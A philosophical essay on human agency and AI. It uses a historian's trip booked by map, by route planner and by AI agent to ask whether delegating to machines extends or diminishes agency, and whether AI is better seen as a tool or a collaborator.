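# Machines as tools or collaborators, and what each does to human agency

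## What agency, planning and delegation are

Agency is the capacity to act for one's own goals, based on what one takes to be true. Philosophers have studied it mainly in individual people, and in recent decades also in groups, animals and machines. People use machines to act, and some machines now do things that look like acting. Both points apply to an AI agent, which is software that divides a task into steps and carries them out with little prompting. A person who uses one hands over some of the decisions as well as the work. People disagree about whether this increases or reduces the person's agency, partly because they use the word "agency" for different things.

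### One trip, organised three ways

Ruth, a historian in Graz, has to give a talk at a conference in Ghent on a Thursday morning. In case (a) she organises the trip with a paper map. Tracing the railway lines, she notices that she could stop in Cologne, where her brother lives. She decides to leave on Tuesday to spend an evening with him, and buys her tickets at the station.

In case (b) Ruth uses a route planner. She types in the two cities and the latest time she can arrive, and the program lists four connections in order of duration. She chooses the second, because the first leaves her only six minutes to change trains in Frankfurt. She buys the ticket and reserves a hotel herself.

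In case (c), Ruth writes one sentence asking an AI agent to get her to the conference and back for under 700 euros. The agent reads her calendar and the conference website, picks a flight on Wednesday evening and a return on Friday, reserves a room near the venue and pays with her card. She learns about these choices from the confirmation.

In each case she gets to Ghent, and a colleague could say that she had organised the trip. In case (c) she wrote a sentence, but it is less clear that she booked a hotel, decided to fly, or chose Wednesday and so chose not to see her brother.

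### Action under a description

Wittgenstein asked what is left over when one subtracts the fact that an arm goes up from the fact that someone raises it. The standard answer comes from a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets out in detail. On his account, a desire for some end, together with a belief that the act will serve it, both makes sense of the act and causes it. The causal condition separates the reason a person acted on from other reasons he had. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber wanting a haircut, and also wants a cream soda, which he believes Gus sells. If only the wish for a haircut moved him, only that wish explains his going. Later philosophers put an intention between the reason and the movement, since a person can want clean teeth, know that dentists clean them, and still stay at home.

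Elizabeth Anscombe held that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. She also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it. If someone asks Ruth in case (a) why she is leaving on Tuesday, she will mention her brother. If someone asks her in case (c) why she is flying on Wednesday evening, and she hasn't yet opened the confirmation, she can only reply that she didn't know she was.

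Anscombe and Davidson agree that one event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Someone who flips a switch turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. For Davidson these are three descriptions of one action, which is intentional only under the first two. Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for the way a description of what someone did can shrink to a finger movement or stretch to include the consequences. Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature".

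In case (c) the accordion effect stretches from a few keystrokes to distant results. What Ruth did is intentional under the description "getting a trip to Ghent booked", but not under "booking a flight for Wednesday evening", if that booking is her doing at all. This gives a partial answer about delegation. The more the machine settles, the fewer the descriptions under which Ruth meant the outcome. A harder question remains open, because a system that selects among options stands between Ruth and her hotel room, whereas only wires stand between the finger and the lamp.

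Another well-known problem for the causal account is that reasons can cause an outcome in the wrong way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that loosening his hold would do it. These thoughts unnerve him so much that his grip loosens, but he does not loosen it intentionally. In another of Davidson's cases, a gunman misses his victim, but the shot stampedes wild pigs that trample the victim. Causal theorists therefore require that the reasons cause the outcome in the right way, but they disagree about what the right way is. Mele and Moser propose, roughly, that the outcome must follow the person's plan. This handles the pig case well, because the gunman did not plan a stampede. It helps less with case (c), because Ruth's plan specifies almost nothing between the sentence she types and her arrival in Ghent, so nearly any booking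 under 700 euros would follow it.

### Agency as a profile

If agency requires beliefs and desires, it is hard to say whether a machine can act, because philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett accept that a system has beliefs whenever attributing them predicts its behavior well, a standard many machines meet. Realists require internal states with the right contents, and it is far from obvious that artificial systems have them.

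Christian List and Philip Pettit avoided the difficulty with a functional definition, which they developed to explain how firms, courts and states can be agents. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, gives it in List's wording. An agent, whatever it is made of, has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to interact with its surroundings on the basis of both. A paper map clearly doesn't meet this definition. The route planner represents a rail network, but it does little beyond displaying a list. The AI agent in case (c) arguably meets all three conditions, because it holds information about fares and dates, has a task that guides what it does next, and can spend money.

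Some philosophers think this standard is far too easy to meet. Enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living things, require an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings and to have norms that come from its own need to stay in existence. A bacterium meets these conditions, but Barandiaran and Almendros, as Fourie reports, applied them to current large language models and concluded that the models are not agents. On that view Ruth is the only agent in case (c) and has merely used an elaborate device. But whether we call the device an agent matters less than one might expect to the question of what delegation does to Ruth, because something other than Ruth still selected Wednesday, and the functional vocabulary can describe how.

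In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a 2025 working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton name seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent. As an illustration, the table applies their list to the two programs in the story of Ruth's trip.

| Capacity | Route planner, case (b) | AI agent, case (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the surroundings, of its own state and of the acts open to it | Stations and timetables | Fares, rooms, Ruth's calendar, the steps already taken |
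| Goal-directedness | One built-in criterion, duration | Ghent and back for under 700 euros, as Ruth asked |
| Expectation: giving possible acts an expected value | Travel times | Price, timing and distance from the venue together |
| Decision-making: selecting an act and starting it | Ruth selects | Selects the flight and the room, and pays |
| Planning and self-monitoring over a sequence of acts | Lists the trains; Ruth does the rest | Books the flight, then a room for matching nights, and tries another hotel if the first is full |
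| Learning from the gap between expectation and outcome | Hardly any | Within the task, and across tasks if it keeps a memory |
| Autonomy: exercising the other six without outside control | Hardly any | From Ruth's sentence to the confirmation |

Chai and Railton picture each agent as a point in a space with these capacities as its dimensions. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle is low in that space, as is a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the plan of a room. They see little reason not to call either an agent, as long as one keeps its limits in view. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, had already argued on similar grounds against any single threshold between agents and everything else, which in their view hinders careful thought about the ethics of such systems. But a profile of capacities doesn't give a court the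 yes or no it needs when it must decide whether a contract binds someone.

A profile of the seven capacities is more useful for judging the effect on human agency, though, because delegation divides them between a person and a machine. In present systems, people typically set the goal, as when a passenger gives a driverless taxi an address, and the system forms sub-goals and carries them out. Chai and Railton's example, which is close to case (c), is an agent that knows a user's tastes. When she asks for a cinema ticket for a given evening, it checks the schedules and reviews and buys one without further prompting.

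### Plans and who fills them in

Examples about switches and cinema tickets don't cover how people act over weeks and months. Michael Bratman's theory of planning agency, which he has developed since the 1980s, starts from the fact that people have little time to deliberate and many activities to coordinate. They therefore form intentions well in advance. Such an intention settles a question. Someone who finds Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally attractive for a holiday can pick Daytona Beach and stop thinking about it, without judging it the better choice. The intention also helps her coordinate her other plans, because once the destination is fixed she can ask for leave and reserve a room. It would do neither if she kept reopening the question, so intentions have to resist reconsideration to some degree.

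The plans that people make in this way are partial. In January Ruth intends to speak in Ghent in May, and her plan contains nothing else. Later she adds subplans, which fill in the details: a day, a train, a bed for the night. Bratman holds that plans must stay coherent as people fill them in. Ruth has to choose a way of getting to Ghent before it is too late, and whatever she adds must be consistent with the rest of the plan. The plan also rules out conflicting options. Once she intends to be in Ghent on Thursday morning, she no longer considers an invitation to teach in Graz at that time, however much she might have enjoyed it.

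Bratman treats these future-directed intentions as a distinct state of mind with its own rational requirements. Sergio Tenenbaum disagrees, arguing that the requirements on carrying out a plan with several steps are the same ones that govern any action in progress, so a separate state isn't needed to explain them. On either view, somebody has to fill in the details that a plan leaves open.

Delegation, in these terms, is giving someone or something else part of a plan to fill in. With the map, Ruth fills every gap herself. The route planner suggests options and she chooses one. The AI agent both finds the options and chooses, and its choices then constrain Ruth much as her own would. The Wednesday flight rules out a dinner she had forgotten to enter in her calendar, and if the fare is non-refundable, the plan gains a stability she never gave it. Ruth also loses a chance to discover new ends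 while planning. In case (a), she thought of seeing her brother while tracing the line through Cologne. She found one of her ends while working out the means, which makes it harder to draw a clear division between a person who sets the end and a machine that finds the means.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure how much planning AI agents can take over. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human expert if the AI system completes it half the time. The best models then stood at around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published new results on 20 November 2026. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now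 finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and the doubling time is near 3.6 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes clear that the hours are a human expert's, not the machine's running time, and that the estimates rest on software tasks. METR's November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), says in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and it reports that models did worse on work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data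 inside OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI completes in real research work are far shorter than the benchmark suggests. Ruth's trip would take her an afternoon to plan, so length is unlikely to be the obstacle. It is less clear whether an AI agent has the judgement to plan it well, including judgement about what matters to her.

### Autonomy, control and the feeling of acting

Writers on AI often use "autonomy" differently from philosophers. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses it to mean the capacity to act without external direction or control, and Chai and Railton's seventh capacity is much the same. In people, the word usually refers to self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates several levels of action, from involuntary behaviour, through goal-directed activity (which a spider is capable of) and intentional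 action, to the autonomous acts of a self-conscious human being. Harry Frankfurt explained the top level by the ability to reflect on one's desires and identify with some of them. Bratman explains it by lasting policies that establish where a person stands. So a clerk who carries out instructions she despises acts intentionally, and exercises agency, but with little autonomy in this sense. A booking system may run for hours without supervision, and so be autonomous in the first sense, yet have no view about which of its goals to endorse.

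Control is different again, and it has at least two parts: starting something and guiding it while it goes on. Agency usually involves both, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* records Kieran Setiya's argument that guidance without initiation can be enough for acting intentionally. In case (c), Ruth does the reverse, initiating without guiding. She could have kept more control with little extra work by telling the agent to ask before it paid. She would then have had the power to stop the purchase, even if she never used it.

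A person's sense of agency is her feeling of being the one who brings something about. Ruth may feel entirely in charge as she types her sentence, and in case (a) she may feel that the railway timetable is deciding for her. Neither feeling is enough to show what she did, because a sense of agency can mislead.

### Range and self-direction

Claims that machines extend or diminish human agency can concern either range or self-direction. Range is how much a person can bring about. Self-direction is how far what she brings about comes from her own ends, judgement and choices. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note a similar division within the idea of autonomy, which writers sometimes connect with the range of actions open to an agent and sometimes with freedom from outside constraint.

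A machine can increase a person's range while reducing her self-direction. Compared with the map, the AI agent in case (c) increases Ruth's range. It saves her an afternoon, compares more fares than she would have patience for, and lets her accept a second conference that she would otherwise have had no time to arrange. It also reduces her self-direction, because the day, the means of travel and the missed evening in Cologne did not result from her own judgement. Two people may therefore agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about whether the software has extended Ruth's agency or diminished it.

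Range and self-direction need not move in opposite directions. The route planner in case (b) shows Ruth connections she would have missed on the map and leaves the choice to her, which probably increases her range with little loss of self-direction. If her university required her to use a system that chose her hotel for her from a short approved list, both would fall.

Counting decisions is a poor way to measure self-direction. If Ruth truly doesn't care which evening she flies, she gives up very little by letting software pick one. The notion is also complicated because an outcome can fit a person's ends without her having judged or chosen much. Suppose the agent had found her brother's address in her correspondence, inferred that she would like to see him, and routed her through Cologne. She would have exercised no more judgement than in case (c), but the trip would fit her ends better,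 perhaps as well as the one she planned with the map. Someone who cares chiefly that outcomes match a person's ends would not object. Someone who thinks that agency lies in judging and choosing would say that Ruth was well served but did very little.

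## What makes something a tool

If Ruth was well served and did very little, someone or something else did the rest. A clerk at a travel agency could have booked the same flight and room. Calling the clerk a tool would be an insult, though calling the map one just describes it. The AI agent does much of what the clerk would do, yet most people would hesitate less to call it a tool, and it isn't obvious what justifies this.

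### Five marks, tried on five things

People who call something a tool usually have one or more of five marks in mind: its ends come from the user, it does nothing unless someone uses it, the user controls each step, it has no standing to refuse, and it is not answerable. Something is not answerable if nobody can appropriately hold it to account when things go wrong. The table applies these marks to a hammer, a thermostat, a chess engine, a sheepdog and the AI agent that booked Ruth's trip. "Yes" means the mark applies.

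| Mark | Hammer | Thermostat | Chess engine | Sheepdog | Trip agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends come from the user | Yes | Yes, within the maker's limits | No: its programmers made winning the target | Partly: breeding supplied the urge to herd | Partly: Ruth set the task, others shaped how the agent pursues it |
| Idle unless used | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only until Ruth sends her sentence |
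| User controls each step | Nearly | No | No | No | No |
| No standing to refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though it may balk | Yes, though it may decline |
| Not answerable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The mark about ends fails in its strict form. A chess engine searches for winning moves, while the person who runs it may only want to know where she went wrong in yesterday's game. The sheepdog wants to circle and drive, and the shepherd wants the flock in the pen. Several parties besides Ruth stand behind her agent. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) lists developers, suppliers of data, buyers, deployers, users and overseers, often spread over several organisations. If one of them has tuned the agent to prefer hotels that pay a commission, Ruth's booking serves an end she doesn't know about. Even a hammer has a purpose its maker gave it,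 though people also open bottles with hammers, as the philosopher Holtgrave points out in *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025). Under a looser form of the mark, a thing passes if someone uses it for her own end, whatever its maker intended and whatever goes on inside it. All five examples pass, and a thing that has goals in a thin sense can pass too.

If a tool must be idle when no one is using it, then a thermostat is not a tool, because it keeps heating an empty house. One could say the owner is using it the whole time, as she uses her roof, but then "use" no longer requires her to do anything, and the criterion excludes very little.

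Defining a tool as something its user controls step by step excludes too much. Anyone who could foresee each of the engine's moves would play as well as it does and wouldn't need it. A photographer doesn't follow the physics inside her camera either. In Holtgrave's example, she learns which pictures to expect by trying the camera out, and that is enough for her to work with it. A camera is a tool, so a definition that excludes it must be wrong.

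The other two marks, having no standing to refuse and not being answerable, apply to everything in the table. The dog may lie down in the grass, and the agent may decline a purchase that its maker has ruled out, but nobody has to respect either refusal. If the dog kills a lamb, the neighbour holds the shepherd responsible. The law so far takes a similar view of software. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot count as agents at common law, and predicts that liability will be hardest to settle where systems operate beyond the user's control or direction. Yet these marks don't distinguish tools from other things, since a baby isn't answerable for anything and isn't a tool. Legal standing to refuse also depends on what other people are prepared to grant, so its absence may reveal more about those people than about whoever lacks it.

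### Aristotle's shuttle and Aristotle's slave

The oldest well-known discussion of these questions is in Aristotle's *Politics*, in his account of how a household works. He writes that every craft needs instruments, some lifeless and others living. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the look-out man is a living one. He describes a slave as a living possession, and as an instrument that ranks above other instruments because the slave uses them.

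Aristotle then imagines a world without such people, where instruments work by themselves and do what people want on command or even before it. Legend said the same of Daedalus's statues and of Hephaestus's tripods, which walked unaided into the gods' assembly. If shuttles wove and plectrums played the lyre by themselves, master craftsmen would need no servants and masters would need no slaves. Readers often take this as a prophecy of automation, but it also bears on what makes something a tool, because Aristotle still calls the self-moving shuttle an instrument. He does so even though nobody controls its steps and it may not wait for an order. He evidently didn't think that an instrument had to be idle or closely steered.

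Aristotle also distinguishes instruments of production from instruments of action. A shuttle is an instrument of production because it makes cloth, whereas a bed or a garment provides only its use. He holds that life is action, not production, so the slave, who helps the master live, is an instrument of action. Ruth's agent is closer to an instrument of action than to a shuttle, since it arranges a few days of her life. Like the slave, it also uses other instruments. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools that AI agents can call on, treats those tools as determining what an agent can do. An agent that can only read data has little direct effect on the world, while one with a payment tool can spend money.

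The slave raises a harder problem than the shuttle. In *Politics*, Aristotle tries to make "living instrument" the name of a kind of human being. He claims that some people are slaves by nature because they can follow reason in others but do not possess it themselves. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, the slave is "a living tool and the tool a lifeless slave". A master cannot be friends with him as a slave, but can be friends with him as a man, because there is some justice between any human beings who can share in a system of law or be party to an agreement. The same person is therefore a tool when considered in his relation to a master and a possible friend when considered apart from it, though what he is does not change.

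Aristotle's attempt to base the relation on a kind of person failed by his own account of the facts. He concedes that slaves often have the bodies of free men, and that some people are slaves only because they were on the losing side of a war. Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, note that he also accepted that slaves use language, feel pleasure and pain, have some virtues and reason through complicated sequences of means. They explain that he kept to his view because he saw no way for citizens to have the leisure that a good life required unless others worked under orders, so he persuaded himself that suitable people existed.

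"Used as a tool" can describe how someone treats a thing or person without describing what that thing or person is. Enslaved people were agents in every sense, yet masters used them as tools, which is a large part of what was wrong with slavery. A thing or person can therefore be an agent and still be used as a tool.

The relation need not tie one thing to one user. A hammer on a shop shelf is a hammer even if nobody has ever swung it. Holtgrave takes the explanation from Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who analysed equipment in *Being and Time*. Asking what a hammer is for leads to nails, which join boards, which form walls, which keep out the weather. It makes no sense to ask what a wild flower is for. If printers made houses in one piece, the hammer would lose its place in that network and would no longer be a tool there, although its weight and shape would be the same. So on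 Heidegger's account too, studying an object's insides cannot settle whether it is a tool.

### The case for calling AI a tool

The historian Yuval Noah Harari told an interviewer on *The Daily Show* that AI is an agent and not a tool, because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls this an error and places it among three framings that compete in public and academic debate. In the first, AI is a competitor that threatens to displace people, and Harari's remark belongs here. In the second, AI is a collaborator with agency alongside the human's, a view she rejects because it puts people and artefacts on the same level. In the third, which she defends, AI is a tool that stays under human control and serves human purposes. Her defence relies on a demanding definition of agency. An agent must act with forethought and intention, regulate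 its own conduct and reflect on itself, and machines at present do none of this.

Ruth's agent casts some doubt on that list. It books a room for nights that match the flight and tries another hotel when the first is full, which looks like modest forethought and self-correction. Self-reflection is the hardest item to dispute. But even if Margaryan is right about all four, lacking them isn't what makes AI a tool, since a volcano lacks them too and isn't a tool. If AI is a tool, it must be because people use it for their own purposes, and this would remain true of a machine that had some forethought.

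Ober and Tasioulas reach a similar position from Aristotle's ethics. They call AI systems "intelligent tools" and borrow Daniel Dennett's line that such systems are not colleagues. They mainly contrast reasoning about means with reasoning about ends. A person can stand back from any goal and ask whether she ought to pursue it, whereas AI systems, as they describe them, optimise for a goal that someone has specified. They acknowledge that these systems can surprise their designers, and give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move that observers thought no human would have made. In their view, an original move doesn't stop the program from being a tool.

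Their comparison dates from June 2024, used GPT-4 as one of its examples and covered only systems that were known then or expected soon. The longer tasks that METR has since recorded don't refute it, because a system can work towards a goal for a week without ever questioning it. Their account is weaker where it says that a tool comes into play only after people have settled the morally important ends and means. Ruth, at least, handed over deciding what mattered as part of the work. She left almost all the means open, and her evening in Cologne in case (a) was an end that came up in choosing them.

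Holtgrave defends the view that AI is a tool. He doesn't deny that one could describe AI as some kind of agent, but he asks what that description adds when a human agent is already there. His central example is a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. At first the robot often spoils complicated pictures, but she learns to give finer instructions, and after a while she knows what it will produce and how to get what she wants. When visitors to the gallery complain that a robot made the painting, it is to her like being told that a brush made it. Holtgrave agrees with her. He thinks the visitors see a second agent because they lack her practical knowledge, much as someone who can't work a toaster might blame it for his burnt hair. On this view, it is better to ask what people can and should do with AI than what AI can and should do.

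He considers the objection that AI gives different outputs for the same input, and replies that chance is compatible with a single agent. Someone who throws dice intends chance to decide the result, and the Dadaists made art that way. This is a good answer for dice, but Ruth intended to get a suitable hotel, not a random one, and left it to the software to find out which hotel was suitable.

It is also unclear how much practical knowledge proves. A shepherd who has worked with a dog for eight years can predict it very well, but the dog still does the herding. Holtgrave allows that a building labourer may be both a tool and an agent, and that the employer's poor handling can't be blamed for the labourer's failures, presumably because the labourer is an agent however predictable he becomes. If so, predictability can't be what removes the robot's agency, and the argument needs a separate reason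 to treat the robot and the labourer differently. Even so, his change of question is useful. When Ruth misses her evening in Cologne, asking whether the software is an agent won't help her, but asking what she should have told it, and whether she knew enough to tell it, might help her next time.

### The case against

Van Biezen (2025), in *AI is not a Tool*, defends Harari's slogan. By "agency" he means only that some systems have reached a new level of decision-making and autonomous action, and he leaves open whether they have goals of their own. He argues that people dismiss the warnings because they tacitly assume that deciding requires consciousness. Since they are sure that computers have none, they conclude that computers don't decide, and stop watching how many decisions pass to them. His examples are social media feeds, financial trading and medical diagnosis. He also recalls that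 in his own years in computing, getting an answer from a database meant writing a careful query, whereas now people shout a rough question at a device and accept what comes back.

This is sound as a point about consciousness, since a chess engine selects a move whether or not there is anything it is like to be one. But it is doubtful that AI is therefore not a tool. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper written for software engineers, distinguishes "agentic" in engineering, which covers goal-directed autonomy, reasoning and the use of tools, from agency in philosophy, which concerns intentional action and its causes in the agent's mental states. Van Biezen says he is using something close to the engineering sense, so he does not confuse the two. But an agent in that sense can still be a tool, as Aristotle's shuttle was. He has shown that AI is not an idle or closely steered tool.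 Often he claims no more than this, since he is arguing against calling AI a "dumb" or "mere" tool.

Harari's version is easier to challenge. In *Nexus* (2024), as van Biezen reports, he rests the claim on the capacity to process information independently and so to replace people in making decisions. A thermostat replaced the person who used to get up and open the valve, so that capacity can't by itself mark a break in history. The capacity to invent new ideas is a better candidate. Harari also warned on television that AI could take power away from us, but "take" suggests that AI has aims of its own, which neither capacity establishes. Don Lim, an IT specialist whose reply van Biezen quotes, overstates the opposite case when he describes current systems as tools that humans create, monitor and control. People do create them, but how closely anyone monitors them varies, and Ruth did not monitor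 at all.

One of van Biezen's own examples fits the tool view fairly well. In April 2025 the United States announced tariffs that matched a simple formula, each country's trade surplus with America divided by its exports there. Chatbots asked for a table of tariffs gave similar figures, and Bastian Leibe, a professor in Aachen, concluded that officials had probably copied a chatbot's table without checking it. This remains conjecture, and van Biezen admits that no scholarly analysis existed when he wrote. If it is true, people used a tool badly, and Leibe himself located the problem "in front of the screen". Van Biezen would agree that the danger comes from people, so his disagreement with Holtgrave is largely about which word is more likely to keep them alert.

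### What the systems are and how to treat them

Much of this dispute mixes a descriptive claim, that these systems are tools, with a normative one, that people should build and treat them as tools. Margaryan's title makes the descriptive claim, but when she explains the tool framing she writes that AI "should remain" under human control, which no one would need to urge about a hammer. Ober and Tasioulas likewise hold that people should understand, develop and deploy AI as intelligent tools.

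Whether machines are tools is a separate question from whether they should be. A company may believe that its present models are tools and hope to build colleagues. Joanna Bryson argued in 2009, in a paper that van Biezen cites, that we fully own robots, and that humanising them dehumanises real people and leads to bad decisions about resources and responsibility. This is a reason to treat robots as tools, and it would keep some of its force if they turned out to have a little agency. Administrators have a similar practical motive because, as *A Moral Agency Framework* observes, settled moral rules already exist for tools and keep responsibility with human beings. Those rules make it convenient to classify machines as tools, but they are not evidence that the classification is correct.

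*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) illustrates the normative claim with a written constitution for a "subordinate agent", drawn from Aristotle's pages on natural slavery. The agent sets no goals or values of its own, does not deliberate about ultimate ends and carries out what a human authority decides. Aristotle's description was false of the people he applied it to, but engineers can try to build a machine that fits it. The agent must obey "lawful and reasoned commands", but it would need some of the judgement that the constitution reserves for its master to recognise which commands those are.

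Others would change people's attitude toward the machine rather than the machine itself. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), which also draws on Heidegger, proposes treating AI as equipment that disappears into use, as a good hammer does. The person supplies the purpose and bears the risk, and a false output is a calibration error rather than a lie. The paper claims that this dissolves the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue what people want. It seems to rename the problem instead, since engineers would still have to calibrate the instrument to serve the person who relies on it. Disappearing into use can also be a drawback, as in case (c), where the software disappeared so completely that Ruth learned of her Wednesday flight from the confirmation.

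The descriptive claim that machines are tools can also be true and still give poor guidance. In an exchange of letters in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026), one correspondent holds that people have agency and any computing machine is just a tool, or a "supertool". The other, Shah, accepts this as a description of the systems but replies that it may understate the practical stakes, because organisations deploy them as if they had agency. An office that lets software approve claims, for example, has given it a clerk's role even if the software is only a tool.

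Ober and Tasioulas limit the normative claim in a way its other defenders tend not to. They argue that if someone built a machine with human powers of reason, using it as a tool would be wrong and would repeat Aristotle's mistake about slaves. They conclude that people should not build one. Their advice to treat AI as a tool therefore depends on the descriptive claim staying true, and somebody has to keep checking that it does. Aristotle's example isn't encouraging, since he had the evidence available to him and a strong interest in ignoring it.

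### Tools that shape what their users want

A tool influences its user's purposes by making some aims easy to think of and others hard, though calling it a tool can suggest that it leaves them alone. Philosophers of technology have long argued that tools have this influence, and FreedomLab's *The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse* traces the birth of their discipline partly to that argument. Ruth came across Cologne while looking at the map. The route planner ranked trains by duration, so she compared travel times. Her request to the AI agent included a price limit but didn't mention her brother.

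Holtgrave describes how tools and materials also shape intentions in art, where this is often welcome. A painter seldom begins with a finished intention. She works one step at a time, and the material influences what she does next. A photographer learning to use her camera gets better at taking the pictures she intends, and she also adjusts her intentions to what the camera can do. Some philosophers go further and count certain tools as parts of the user's mind.

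This weakens even the looser form of the mark about ends. If using a thing helps to produce the end, the thing is not just serving an end the user already had. The end can still be the user's own. Ruth adopted the evening in Cologne as soon as she thought of it, and would have been glad to explain why. A friend's remark could have given her the same idea, and nobody would say that the friend had made her less self-directed.

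Defenders of the tool view should worry most about cases in which somebody has arranged the influence and the user can't see it. Margaryan warns that people may come to depend on the logic that tools encode as well as on the tools, and that this logic may diminish their autonomy. The warning is right, but it weakens her position, because it means that keeping AI a tool is not enough to keep the human in charge. Suppose the route planner in case (b) ranked its connections by the commission each railway paid, under the heading "recommended". Ruth would still compare four trains and pick one, and the planner would still be a tool she used to get to Ghent, but somebody else would have influenced her choice without her knowing it.

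## What makes something a collaborator, and whether present machines qualify

Ruth compares the four trains by herself. If a colleague, Marta, were going to the same conference and the two of them spent an evening settling the days and connections, they would have planned the trip together. The AI agent in case (c) does more of the planning than Marta would, but that doesn't mean Ruth plans the trip with it, because one party can do a great deal for another without the two doing anything together.

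### Walking together and walking side by side

Two people walking down a street at the same pace, a metre apart, could be friends out for a walk or strangers who happen to be going the same way, and a film of their legs might not show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* presents the problem as a subtraction, like Wittgenstein's about the raised arm: what remains when you take away what each person did from what they did together? In John Searle's example, it starts to rain in a park, and people run from all sides to a shelter in the middle. If the same people made the same movements as dancers in a piece composed for that park, they would be doing something together, which they are not when each is just running from the rain.

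People can coordinate their actions without collaborating. In *Three strategies for shared intention*, Butterfill (2025) imagines two unsociable people washing dishes side by side in a cramped kitchen. They anticipate each other's movements to avoid colliding, perhaps very skilfully, but they aren't washing the dishes together. Most philosophers therefore look for the difference in a shared intention, meaning whatever state distinguishes acting together from acting in parallel, though they disagree about what that state is.

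Michael Bratman builds it out of the ordinary intentions of individuals. On his account Anna and Ben share an intention to walk to the river if and only if three conditions hold:

1. Anna intends that they walk to the river, and Ben intends that they walk to the river.
2. Each intends that they do so in accordance with and because of both intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh.
3. All this is common knowledge between them: each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

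Subplans mesh when it is possible to carry them all out. If Anna plans to paint a house green all over and Ben plans to paint it purple all over, they don't yet share an intention to paint it. Each must also be disposed to restore the fit if it breaks down, so a lucky match isn't enough. But they may have quite different reasons. Members of rival parties can pass a law together even when each side finds the other's motives unacceptable.

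David Velleman saw a difficulty in the first condition. To intend something is to settle it, and Anna can't settle whether they both walk, because part of that is up to Ben. Bratman replies that she can intend it if she can reasonably predict that he will do his part, much as someone can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if she can count on the weather. Whichever of them is right about intention, someone who collaborates with another person no longer settles the outcome alone, so she gives up a little self-direction even when everything goes well.

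Searle doubts that ordinary intentions can ever add up to a shared one. He imagines business graduates who have learned from Adam Smith that selfishness benefits everybody. Each sets out to do his part in helping humanity by getting rich, but nobody would say that they are acting together. Searle concludes that a "we-intention", which has the form "we are doing this", is a state in an individual's head that can't be analyzed into anything simpler. He takes it to be a biological phenomenon. A person can have one by mistake, as when he thinks he is helping a stranger push a stalled car but the stranger is only stretching his calves before a run.

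Margaret Gilbert starts from what people walking together may demand of each other. If Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up, she is entitled to rebuke him, which suggests to Gilbert that he owes it to her to keep pace. The two have a joint commitment. It comes into force when both have openly expressed their readiness, and neither can end it without the other's agreement. Bratman accepts that such obligations usually accompany shared intentions but denies that they are essential. Two people can raid a village together, he argues, and the lazy one surely has no duty to loot harder. Gilbert answers that the obligations she means aren't moral ones, and that they hold even between partners in crime. Many philosophers find her ban on leaving unilaterally too strong. Still, Bratman's three conditions leave out something she noticed, which is that a friend who turns down a side street without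 a word has wronged his companion, or at least been rude, while a stranger who does the same has done neither.

The walkers are equals, but in a lot of joint work one party has authority over the other. Scott Shapiro showed how to extend Bratman's account to such cases. The boss intends the subordinate to adopt orders as subplans and to revise any subplans that conflict with them, the subordinate intends to do so, and both facts are common knowledge. Bratman's first condition still applies, so the boss and the subordinate must each intend that they do the activity. Shapiro prefers a weaker view, on which the participants need only accept a shared plan.

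### Accounts that ask for less

Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, argues that people can act together without a shared intention. The argument rests on the example of a ballet company of narcissists. Every dancer wants the audience's whole attention, would gladly perform alone if the others didn't turn up, and intends only to dance her own part. An authoritarian choreographer makes all the decisions, so the company has no intention of its own either, yet the dancers plainly give a performance together.

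On Salomone-Sehr's analysis, people act together if and only if their activities conform to a common plan and the plan helps explain why they jointly conform to it. A plan here is a triple, P = ⟨A, G, h⟩, where A is a set of actions, G a set of purposes, and h a function representing how the actions depend on one another. For Ruth's trip, A would include choosing a flight, paying for it and boarding it; G would contain being in Ghent on Thursday morning; and h would represent the fact that she can't board before somebody pays. Because the plan must help explain the conformity, two strangers who happen to pick up bottles on the same beach on the same day don't count as acting together.

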